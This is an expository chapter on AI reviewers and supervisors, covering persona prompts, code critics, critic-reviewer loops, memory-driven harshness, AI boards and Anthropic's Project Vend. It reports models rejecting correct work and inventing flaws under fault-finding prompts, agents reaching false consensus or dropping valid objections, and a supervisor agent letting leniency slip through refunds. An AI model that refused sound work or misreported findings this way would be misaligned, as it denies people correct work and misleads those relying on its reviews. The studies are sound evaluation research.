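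### Real flaws and invented ones

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to count correct criticisms. They collected human reviews of 600 papers from three conferences and had five AI systems review the same papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, extracted the flaws raised in the reviews, checked them against the paper and discarded any that were wrong or invented. It then merged the rest into one list per paper and marked each flaw as critical (a methodological error or flawed proof) or minor (a typo or formatting problem). A reviewer's recall was the share of the listed flaws it had raised.

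| Reviewer | Recall, critical flaws | Recall, minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found twice as many critical flaws as people did, DeepReview found slightly more, and the other three found fewer. Reviewer2 gets its results by writing questions about each aspect of the paper, answering them and turning the answers into a review, not by adopting a persona. TreeReview also breaks the review into questions and ran on a model of similar size, but it spent about a quarter of its effort on presentation and formatting, so the choice of questions matters too.

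The recall figures are relative, because the list contains only flaws that some reviewer raised. Suppose one reviewer raises eight real critical flaws and another raises three, two of them the same. The list has nine entries, so their recall is 89% and 33%. If the paper really has 20 critical flaws, the true figures are 40% and 15%. A reviewer that raises more points also contributes more of the list it is scored against. The ranking is useful, but Reviewer2's 64.4% recall doesn't mean that it misses only about a third of a paper's flaws.

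About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised and about 16.2% of those CycleReviewer raised were invented, all of them minor. These rates imply much higher precision than the 31.5% in Song's experiment, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Song accepted only planted errors as real, while Phan and colleagues accepted anything the judge model rated as valid. A judge model can also make the same mistakes as the reviewers and accept an invented flaw as real.

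The judge wasn't accurate enough to measure invention rates this low. Fifteen experienced researchers repeated its checks on 25 papers, and in 78% of cases they agreed with it about whether a flaw was valid. The 22% disagreement is larger than any of the invention rates, so the exact figures aren't reliable, though the gap between Reviewer2 and CycleReviewer is probably real.

The judge may have found no invented critical flaws partly because critical flaws are harder to disprove. A minor flaw is often a claim about what is on the page, such as a missing label, and the judge can refute it by looking. A critical flaw is more often an opinion, such as that the comparison with older methods is unfair, and the paper rarely contains evidence against it. An objection that the hearing-aid plan "underestimates the market leader" would pass the same check whether or not it is true. The five systems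 were also writing ordinary conference reviews, and tests on code show that orders to find a fault can produce much worse invented faults.

Phan and colleagues also checked whether reviewers found more flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones. Human reviewers did, and the difference was larger for critical flaws than for minor ones. None of the five AI systems showed a significant difference. The researchers consider this the strongest evidence that AI reviewers fall short of human judgment, but the comparison is partly circular, because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews. The decisions are also noisy. The researchers cite an experiment at one conference which suggested that as many as 23% of acceptances could change with different reviewers.

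The result is still a warning for strategy work. If a reviewer raises about as many critical flaws in a good plan as in a bad one, a company can't use the number of flaws to decide which plan to drop.

Planted errors avoid the problem of an incomplete list. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model map the claims and evidence in 257 published papers and then rewrite single passages so that they contradicted the rest. This gave 1,164 altered versions, some with a contradiction in a main claim and others in a minor detail. The researchers' own system reads each paper once for an outline, once in detail, and once to write the review. In four attempts, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Some of that lead came from the underlying model, because a rival system also improved considerably when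 given the same Claude model.

The same systems were much worse at finding real errors in papers that their authors had withdrawn with a note explaining why. A judge model counted a review as an exact match if it identified the error described in the note, and as a similar match if it raised a comparable concern.

| System | Exact match | Similar match | Distance from human choice of weaknesses |
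|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass reading | 16.1% | 26.1% | 0.164 |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% | 0.306 |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% | 0.058 |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% | 0.072 |

The last column, from a separate test on other papers, measures how far each system's mix of criticisms differs from that of human reviewers, with 0 meaning an identical mix. AgentReview relies most on roles. It casts models as reviewers, authors and committee chairs, and gives the reviewers traits such as being knowledgeable or not. Its mix of criticisms was closest to that of human reviewers, yet it exactly identified only about a third as many errors as the three-pass system did. The four systems ran on different models, so the comparison can't prove that role-play was the cause, but it does show that a critique can resemble an expert's in the topics it covers and still miss errors.

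Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, but the systems were designed for machine learning, so the low scores may understate the systems' ability. The contrast with planted errors still matters for a memo. The wrong revenue total in the hearing-aid example resembles a planted contradiction, because the document contains the figures needed to detect it. A mistaken belief about why customers buy is more like the errors that led to the withdrawals.

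### The same paper under different roles

Experiments that give AI reviewers the same document but different roles suggest that roles easily change the scores, change which topics the critique covers when the prompt names those topics, and rarely improve accuracy.

Assigning a role most clearly changes the scores. Chen and colleagues had three models review papers as an undergraduate, a PhD student, an industry expert and a professor. On the conference's scale, an 8 means "accept, good paper". Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an 8 57.7% more often as a PhD student than without a role, and 53.5% more often as a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert. DeepSeek-V3's share of 8s never rose by more than 20.5%.

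The professor role surprisingly gave more generous scores than the baseline prompt, which named no role, and the wording of the prompts may explain why. The baseline described the model as "a very strict reviewer" and warned it not to give high scores uniformly. The professor prompt kept the word "strict" but dropped the warning, and the PhD student prompt dropped both. Some of the generosity therefore probably comes from removing instructions about tone, an effect the researchers did not test separately. They also didn't report whether any role brought the scores closer to the conference's decisions. The models already gave rejected papers higher scores than people did, so a role that makes them more generous is likely to widen that gap.

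The role also changed the topics. As an industry expert, GPT-4o wrote more about "scalability" and "real-world" use, and Claude wrote more about "applications". The industry prompt itself tells the reviewer to look for practical applications, scalability and relevance to real-world scenarios. A firm can get the same shift by adding those subjects to its criteria, where anyone can read the list and see what is missing.

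Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they separated structure from style. One prompt told the model to sound like a human reviewer, with natural phrasing and light hedging. Another dropped the style instructions and required every weakness to point to a particular section, table, equation or setting in the paper.

| Prompt | Specificity (references to the paper) | Actionability (suggestions an author could carry out) | Faithfulness (claims backed by evidence) |
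|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.0 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| Style only | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| Structure only | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.50 |

The structured prompt demanded specific reviews and got far more of them, but it also had the lowest faithfulness. A reviewer required to cite something for every objection seems to cite things that don't support it, much as models quoting a legal authority sometimes overstate what it supports. In both cases the requirement is still worthwhile because an adjudicator can check the reference.

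Three raters scored 160 reviews of 40 papers. They gave the human reviews an average of 7.1, compared with 5.4 for AI reviews from the plain prompt and 6.7 for AI reviews from a revised prompt that combined structure and style. Experienced reviewers who compared the reviews side by side most often chose the human one as the most faithful.

### Expert roles and correct answers

A generous or severe reviewer can still be right about which objections hold, so accuracy has to be tested separately. *Playing Pretend* (2025), a study from the Wharton School, tested factual accuracy by giving six models difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and law, with and without a persona. Telling a model that it was an expert in the question's subject made no significant difference, except for one model. Giving it the role of someone with little knowledge, such as a young child, generally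 lowered its accuracy. A possible explanation is that the model already uses what it knows, so calling it an expert can't add knowledge, but a role can lead it to use less of what it has.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested personas on judging answers instead of giving them. Small models received a question, the correct answer and a solution written by another model, and had to say whether the solution was right. The personas included a strict judge, who holds solutions to a high standard, and a lenient one, who gives partial credit and forgives errors. Each model made 64,824 judgments under each persona, either as a one-word verdict or after reasoning at length. The table shows how often the judgments were correct.

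| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | After reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |

The personas barely affected the two strongest judges. The weaker ones lost 10 to 12 points when the persona pushed them in a direction they were susceptible to. The researchers suggest that Llama accepted any reasonable attempt when told to be lenient, and that Phi-4-mini doubted correct solutions when told to be strict. More reasoning made Phi-4-mini much easier to sway, perhaps because it gave the persona more text to influence.

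For one-word verdicts, Qwen3-4B improved by 0.8 to 2.2 points under all six personas. The strict and lenient personas both helped even though they ask for opposite things, so the gain can't have come from their instructions about severity. Any extra instruction might have had the same effect.

These judges had the correct answer in front of them, which a reviewer of a strategy memo never has. A persona could change only how closely a solution had to match that answer. In a strategy review, a persona can also change what counts as right, as it did when an activist and an investor chose different clothing businesses. The stability of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 is therefore encouraging for checks such as whether a total is correct or a spending limit has been broken, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a persona will distort an opinion on the whole plan.

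### One persona or several

*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings, because its personas improved accuracy. The system judges research ideas taken from conference papers. It searches the literature, the web and code repositories for evidence, then draws five reviewers at random from a pool of academic personas. Each persona has a background, reviewing habits and a degree of familiarity with each kind of source. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays all the reviewers, and the system combines their scores.

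The system correctly predicted whether the conference had accepted the paper behind an idea in 75.6% of 217 cases, compared with 65.4% for the best rival method. Results got worse when the researchers removed the personas. Adding more reviews helped with or without personas, but repeated runs without personas soon stopped improving, while runs with different personas continued to gain. A single reviewer ranked groups of ideas worse with a persona than without one. The researchers attribute this to a single persona replacing the model's own bias with the persona's.

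The averaging formula given earlier, s²(r + (1 − r) ÷ k), shows how both results can be true. To use invented numbers, suppose the errors of plain runs have a variance (s²) of 1 and a correlation (r) of 0.6. Each persona is a slightly worse judge, with a variance of 1.2, but different personas make less similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.4.

| Reviewers | Plain runs | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
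| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

A single persona does worse than none, but five personas together do better than five plain runs, and the advantage grows with the number of reviewers. *Playing Pretend* is consistent with this, since it tested one persona at a time. The result is also consistent with the limits of panels that Laddha and colleagues found. Their best panel of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the models shared most of their mistakes and voting could correct few of them.

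But the variety in *InnoEval* may not come from the roles. Qiao and colleagues hide part of the evidence from each persona, depending on which sources it is supposed to know well. Five reviewers who read different selections of evidence would disagree even if the prompt called them all "reviewer". The researchers did not report a test that varied the evidence without using personas, so the personas' contribution is unknown. Their results suggest that the evidence matters a great deal, because restricting the search to papers, without websites or code, also made the verdicts less accurate.

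The accuracy measure is also limited, because a verdict counts as correct when it matches a conference committee's decision. A panel of simulated academics may be good at predicting what real academics will accept without being good at judging whether an idea is sound. The closest equivalent in a firm would be predicting how the board will vote.

For the hearing-aid plan, this supports giving the director, competitor and regulator different documents more than it supports adding a fourth or fifth character who reads the same file. The firm can easily test what the characters add by deleting the first sentence of the director's prompt, "You are a non-executive director who must vote on this plan", and keeping the criteria and the board's spending limits. It could then run both versions on a copy of the plan with planted flaws and compare the results.

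## Code review: invented objections, false agreement and wrong rejections

Researchers can check a reviewer's objections to code by running the program, and its objections to a maths solution with a numerical answer by comparing the answer with the correct one, so they don't have to rely on another reader's opinion. They can also count how often the reviewer accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work. Instructions to look for faults usually reduce wrong acceptances and increase wrong rejections, and the increase can be much larger than the reduction.

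### More bugs caught, and more invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that raters could check whether a critique had found a known bug.

Other programmers from the same pool reviewed the code without AI help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the programmers' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. But the human reviews contained far fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs.

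The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and so did the chance of including a false one. The researchers built a control for this. Their system generated several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total:

total = estimated quality + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, describes this as adjusting how aggressively the system looks for problems. The researchers did not know which setting was best. Telling a persona to be ruthless probably also changes the balance between finding real problems and inventing them, but the user can't see by how much.

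When programmers started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and seldom added new ones. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those of programmers working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. This supports having a person filter a model's objections. However, the programs were short, and programmers could test any comment they doubted, whereas a director usually can't test an objection to a market-entry plan.

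### Orders to find a fault

Some published prompts strongly push the model to object. SkillsMP's *bmad-review-adversarial-general* is a copy of a review prompt from BMad, a set of workflows for developing software with AI. The prompt is meant for any kind of content and casts the model as a cynical reviewer. Its forced-fault instruction tells the model to assume that problems exist and requires at least ten issues. BMad Method's documentation, *Adversarial Review*, warns that a model instructed this way will find problems "even when they don't exist", so a person has to filter the results.

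The quota has the same weakness as the one in the Indian accountants' prompt. The hearing-aid plan has five planted flaws, so at least five of the ten issues would be false alarms or trivial complaints.

A prompt can have a similar effect without mentioning a quota or a hostile role. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each task had one correct program and one with a bug. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another asked for a verdict and then a short explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks.

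| Model | Correct code rejected: yes or no only | Correct code rejected: with explanation | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: yes or no only | Buggy code accepted: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
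| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer buggy programs than with the yes-or-no prompt but rejected 77 more correct ones. All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but the effect was much smaller for Claude and Gemini. Asking for an explanation alone slightly reduced wrong rejections by Gemini and Mistral. All five models are now old, so current ones may reject fewer correct programs.

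The models gave their verdicts before their explanations, so writing an explanation can't have caused a rejection. The request itself seems to have changed the verdict. The longest prompt asks for further work only if the answer is "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. Song's review template also asks for a suggested fix with each finding. A firm could instead ask for fixes only after the adjudicator has accepted the findings.

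Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by the main reason given. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it saw an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the invented objections therefore looked serious, so an adjudicator can't filter them out by discarding those that seem trivial.

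The share of correct objections also depends on how much of the work is wrong. Half the programs in this test had bugs, but most claims in a finished memo are probably sound. Suppose a memo makes 50 claims, 5 of them wrong, and the reviewer has GPT-4o's error rates from the table.

| Prompt | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 4.9 of 5 | 11.8 of 45 | 29% |
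| With explanation and fix | 5 of 5 | 32.9 of 45 | 13% |

If half the claims were wrong, the same rates would give precisions of 79% and 58%. A reviewer's error rates on strategy will differ from its rates on code, but its precision will still depend on how many of the claims are wrong. A reviewer that looks accurate on a test full of planted errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a good plan.

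### A critic for the reviewer

One remedy is to have another model criticize the review before anyone acts on it. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Review*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A reviewer reads some code and writes a review. A critic with a fresh context then checks whether each flaw the reviewer reported is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer responds, and they continue until they agree or reach five rounds. Neither edits the code during the exchange.

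The researchers ran the method on 100 real proposals to change software and compared its comments with those of the human reviewers. GPT-5.2 decided which comments matched. They scored each method by F1, the measure defined earlier that combines precision and recall. When the matches pair up one to one, F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (AI comments + human comments)

If the AI makes five comments, the people made three and one of them matches, F1 is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

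| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, original prompts | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Three reviewers and a model that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Two separate reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompts | 0.533 |

With the original prompts, the reviewer and critic together did worse than the reviewer alone. Qiu and Gill found two different failures in individual cases. In one case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three doubts. The critic accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge marked three of the final review's five comments as fabricated, and F1 was 0.25.

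In the other case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic objected. The researchers confirmed by hand that the objection was correct. The reviewer answered confidently but cited no code, the critic dropped the objection, and the review omitted the bug. The method with three separate reviewers caught it. Those reviewers never saw each other's comments, so none could talk another out of a valid objection.

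Both failures come from instructions that let the critic end the exchange only by agreeing, which it could do by accepting weak objections or dropping a good one. Qiu and Gill call the result false consensus. Readers who see two reviewers reach the same verdict may mistake it for independent confirmation.

The revised prompts replaced the critic's two verdicts, agree and disagree, with three:

- Agree. The reviewer must then keep every flaw in its review unchanged.
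- Disagree with evidence. The critic quotes code that contradicts a flaw, and the reviewer must correct or drop it.
- Disagree with a concern. The critic doubts a flaw but can't point to code that refutes it. The reviewer must then quote code that confirms the flaw or code that disproves it.

The reviewer was also told not to approve the code merely because the critic called a concern speculative. If the models followed these rules, a confident tone could no longer settle a dispute.

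The change does more to prevent dropped bugs than to prevent speculation from piling up. The reviewer's new prompt still includes the line "If the critic added a missed bug (under any verdict type), incorporate it." A critic can therefore add a doubtful flaw without quoting anything, and the reviewer has to accept it.

The improvement from 0.457 to 0.533 may also be smaller on new material, because Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and then reported the new score on the same 100 proposals. The scoring also counts a valid comment as a mistake if the human reviewers didn't make it, so a method that finds more real bugs than people do could score worse.

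Another experiment avoided that problem by testing the finished code. An agent using the reviewer and critic fixed 75.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without a review, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The original prompts were enough for a modest gain here.

The review also broke some fixes. One issue asked for a single new option in a program that writes tables. Without a review, the agent made a small change that passed the tests. When there was a review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as irrelevant. The agent rewrote more of the program to handle this case, and the tests failed. A reviewer of the hearing-aid plan could cause a similar problem by asking what happens if customers want home visits, because an obliging author model would add a visiting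 service, with its costs, to a plan for online sales.

### Reviewers told to reject findings

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in widely used software and technical standards, in which AI reviewers challenged the findings instead of the work itself. Some agents proposed defects and argued for them, while others were told to disprove them. Many of the agents trying to disprove a defect saw only the bare claim, so that the proposer's reasoning couldn't influence them. A defect that survived also had to pass a practical test where one was possible, and then a review by a model from another company.

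The reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 proposed defects, or 79%. Project maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the rest, which is better evidence that those defects were real than a benchmark score. But the high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right, since the reviewers were told to reject. Agarwal did not measure recall. If one in 20 of the rejected defects was real, the reviewers wrongly rejected about seven, compared with about 36 that they confirmed.

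Agarwal counts three cases in which the agents unanimously agreed on something false. In the worst, more than 80 agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a security flaw that did not exist. They had all made the same wrong assumption about how the program behaves after a certain check succeeds. One agent then disproved the claim by compiling the program and running three test cases. In a later project, three agents misread the same passage of a specification in the same way, and a stronger model that hadn't seen their work noticed the error.

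Agents also unanimously rejected a real defect. They advised against reporting it because they judged that only an implausibly large file, about 174 megabytes, could trigger it. This sounded reasonable, but nobody had tried to find a smaller file. A person overrode them, and an agent assigned instead to search for a smaller trigger found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The defect later received an official entry in the public register of security flaws.

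Agarwal concludes that unanimity is weak evidence in either direction, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal also concludes that hostile argument catches errors of reasoning but not errors of fact. A model can show from the text that a conclusion doesn't follow. But if a premise is plausible and false, like the hearing-aid plan's claim about factory capacity, every step built on it will look sound.

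The review by another company's model rejected about five reported defects that had passed every other check, roughly 3% of all rejections. In one project, it also found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that the original models had approved. These are modest gains from an inexpensive step. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and didn't test any part of it separately, so it's unclear how much the orders to reject contributed.

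### Weak reviewers and ignored objections

Agarwal's process used capable models, but a firm might use a cheaper model as the reviewer to save money. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the author model fixed and changed only the reviewer. The author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad maths problems once each and got 52 right. Every reviewer saw the same 100 solutions without an answer key and accepted each one or rejected it with a critique. The author model had one chance to revise each rejected solution.

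| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model as the author | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The same model caught the most errors, but its gain of six answers could be chance. It rejected so much that only 41 of its 59 rejections were justified. The reviewer from another company, gpt-oss-20b, objected less than half as often, was right in 27 of 28 cases, and led to a gain that is very unlikely to be chance. A technical problem may have helped it slightly, since Tanveer counted its 16 unreadable reviews as acceptances.

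Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, accepted nearly everything and changed no final answer, while doubling the cost. A strategy team would find this hard to notice, because a report of no findings looks the same whether the plan is good or the reviewer can't understand it. The team could check by planting a few flaws in a copy of the plan and seeing whether the reviewer finds them.

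The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a reviewer's strength, because every reviewer also came from a different company. The difference in final score between the two useful reviewers could be due to chance, but the difference in how often they rejected correct answers could not. The latter difference shows that catching more errors doesn't necessarily lead to better work.

The self-review did little damage mainly because the author model ignored most of its wrong objections. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The author model kept 15 of them and changed the other three, which all became wrong. If it had accepted every objection and made all 18 wrong, the final score would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43, well below the score without review.

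This is why it is risky to tell an author model to address every comment, though the instruction is a natural one to include when sending a memo back for revision. It removes the only protection Tanveer's correct answers had. That risk is another reason for the adjudicator to decide on every finding before the author model sees it.

### A remembered request for blunt criticism

A reviewer can also become too harsh because of something the user said weeks earlier. Many AI products now have persistent memory, in which the model writes notes about the user and loads them at the start of later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users, who described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained about reassurance. The model wrote a note, and in a new session the user asked for a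 brief comment on an argument without requesting strictness.

The test used 40 arguments that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both also among the models tested, had judged sound. Without a note, the five Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With the note, four of them did so in 46% to 65%, and the fifth also did so much more often than without it. The models also gave lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. GPT-5.6 moved in the same direction, but only slightly.

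Most of the notes recorded a single complaint as a standing rule. About 92% contained an explicit instruction for judging the user's work, such as "Rigor over reassurance". Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the error in 22% of wrong maths solutions with such a note and in 16% without one.

Starting a fresh session, the precaution recommended earlier, doesn't remove these notes. Suppose that after a bad forecast, a finance chief told an assistant to stop being polite, while the chief executive asked for encouragement during a difficult month. If both later have their assistants review the hearing-aid plan, the verdicts may differ because of those conversations. The simplest remedy is to run reviews from an account with memory turned off. Liang and colleagues scripted the conversations and loaded every note automatically, so they can't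 say how often this happens in ordinary use.

### When no test can settle the dispute

One of the sound arguments in that study proposed that a company with a new product line should serve existing and new customers at once, because their preferences lie on a spectrum. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 praised the argument for rejecting a false choice, though it also called the evidence vague. With each of ten notes, the model asserted a flaw, and in one review it called that same rejection a straw man.

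The straw-man objection was weak, but one could also dispute that the argument was sound. Romasanta and colleagues warn that trying to pursue two strategies at once can ruin a company, and an experienced director might have attacked the proposal for that reason. A test would show which reviewer was right about code, but in strategy even the researchers' answer key is an opinion, so nobody can measure false alarms as precisely as Jin and Chen did.

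A firm can still roughly measure the reviewer's false alarms. It could correct the five flaws in the hearing-aid plan, have people who know the business confirm that the plan is now sound, and run the reviewer on it. Any serious objection is either a false alarm or something those people missed, and reading ten objections takes less than an hour.

Qiu and Gill's rule for disputes needs a change before it suits strategy. Their reviewer must either confirm a suspected flaw by quoting the code or drop it, which works because the reviewer can usually see the relevant code. Nothing in the hearing-aid plan confirms or refutes a doubt about factory capacity, so a reviewer that followed the rule would have to drop the most important objection. A strategy reviewer also needs to be able to leave a doubt open, like the questions on the regulator's second list.

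Telling a model to reject findings is also less useful in strategy than in code review. Agarwal had about 171 candidates, many of which needed expert work to check. A strategy review might produce 20, and an adjudicator can read them all. A second model can still help by writing the best case against each finding, but it shouldn't delete any findings. If two reviewers disagree, the adjudicator should see both arguments with their evidence, because a version the models have agreed on may leave out a valid objection.

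Access to evidence may help an AI reviewer more than any instruction to be strict. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 records of AI agents doing research. The first judge read only the transcript, in a single call. The second could open all the files and run code, followed a detailed rubric, and had to support each finding with a log line, file name or exact number. The second judge had both higher precision (85.4% against 70.2%) and higher recall (80.7% against 63.5%), whereas stricter prompts usually improve one at the expense of the other. The judges differed in several ways, so access to the files may not explain the whole improvement.

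The hearing-aid maker could do the equivalent by adding the factory's order book to the documents the reviewers already have. Forecasts can't be checked this way because no file contains the answer. When the competitor persona predicts that the market leader will cut its price, the firm can record the prediction with a date and check it after the launch. After a dozen plans, it would know roughly how often such predictions come true.

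## AI directors, an AI chief executive and agent teams

Most of the reviewers described so far read a document and passed their objections to someone else. Some organizations now give AI agents (models that can send messages and use software tools) an ongoing role in which they debate decisions, approve spending or check other agents' work. A skeptic in such a role can act on its objections if it has both the power to stop something and the job of looking for problems. Three recent trials assigned that power and job in different ways.

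### One AI board and six human boards

Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment in which six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents worked on the same business case. INSEAD's abstract of the article on the experiment, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, describes the AI board as a multi-agent simulation that followed standard board procedure and kept a structured memory. Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot*, a column in a magazine for company directors, that every board had the same agenda for a two-hour meeting.

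Independent human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, feasibility, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better in almost every way. Stern quotes the assessors' remarks on three of the criteria.

| Criterion | Human boards | AI board |
|---|---|---|
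| Decision quality | Hesitated and went back and forth between options | Reached clear resolutions with next steps |
| Practicability | Rarely set concrete targets | Matched its plans to the available resources |
| Use of facts | Made little use of the papers sent beforehand | Cited figures and reconciled discrepancies |

The assessors found the AI board weaker on the informal, interpersonal and cultural side of governance, such as building trust.

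The lead on facts is the most believable result, because a model processes every page of a board pack and busy directors often don't. An AI director that reconciles figures would probably catch the wrong revenue total in the hearing-aid plan. But it could also repeat the false claim about factory capacity as fact, since that claim would be in the pack too.

The AI boards' other leads may come from the format. A program can give every agent a turn to speak, so a high participation score requires no judgment. The assessors also called the human discussions difficult to follow and not always well articulated. Transcripts preserve the half-sentences people speak in, whereas models contribute written prose. A stricter comparison would use only the boards' final resolutions, edited into the same style.

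One AI board is also a very small sample. If it were a seventh board of the same kind as the others, it would come first on any given criterion one time in seven. Its lead on nearly all eight criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assessors rated the same meeting on each one and one good impression can raise every score. The AI board's meeting is easy to repeat, and 50 more runs would show whether it keeps reaching the same decision.

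The ratings also can't show which board made the best decision, because they measure how clear, workable and well supported a decision looked. In Huang and colleagues' trading experiment, portfolios backed by better arguments earned no more. A board that hesitated may have noticed a difficulty that the AI board ignored. An earlier experiment, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), used measures closer to results. AI models did better than human participants on market share and profitability in a simulation of the car industry, but faltered when they faced unpredictable events.

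INSEAD's abstract concludes that AI boards can already stress-test options and reveal blind spots. The experiment didn't test that use, because the AI board worked on the case itself instead of reviewing another board's decision. A direct test would give the AI board each human board's resolution and have people who know the case judge its objections. Shekshnia also suggests more modest roles, such as summarizing the board papers, working out alternatives when management proposes only one option, or telling the chair that a good comment was overlooked. The last role resembles that of the model that helped groups choose a job candidate in Córdova and colleagues' trial.

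### A chief executive that approved most requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave an AI supervisor real transactions to control. An agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling items at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and put it under a second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash.

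Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Cash wrote in one message that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash also refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently.

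Cash approved about eight times as many requests as it denied, so roughly eight in nine went through. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A $4 discount on a $20 item still brings in $16, while a full refund brings in nothing. Much of the generosity moved to refunds and credits, which the margin rule didn't cover. A firm that looked only at discounts would have thought Cash's supervision was working.

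The shop started to make money, though Anthropic suggests this may have happened in spite of Cash. The trial can't settle this, because the models, tools and instructions changed in the same period and no shop ran without a chief executive for comparison. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits became longer, but both were more realistic. Like the written criteria in a strategy review, the procedure specified exactly what to check.

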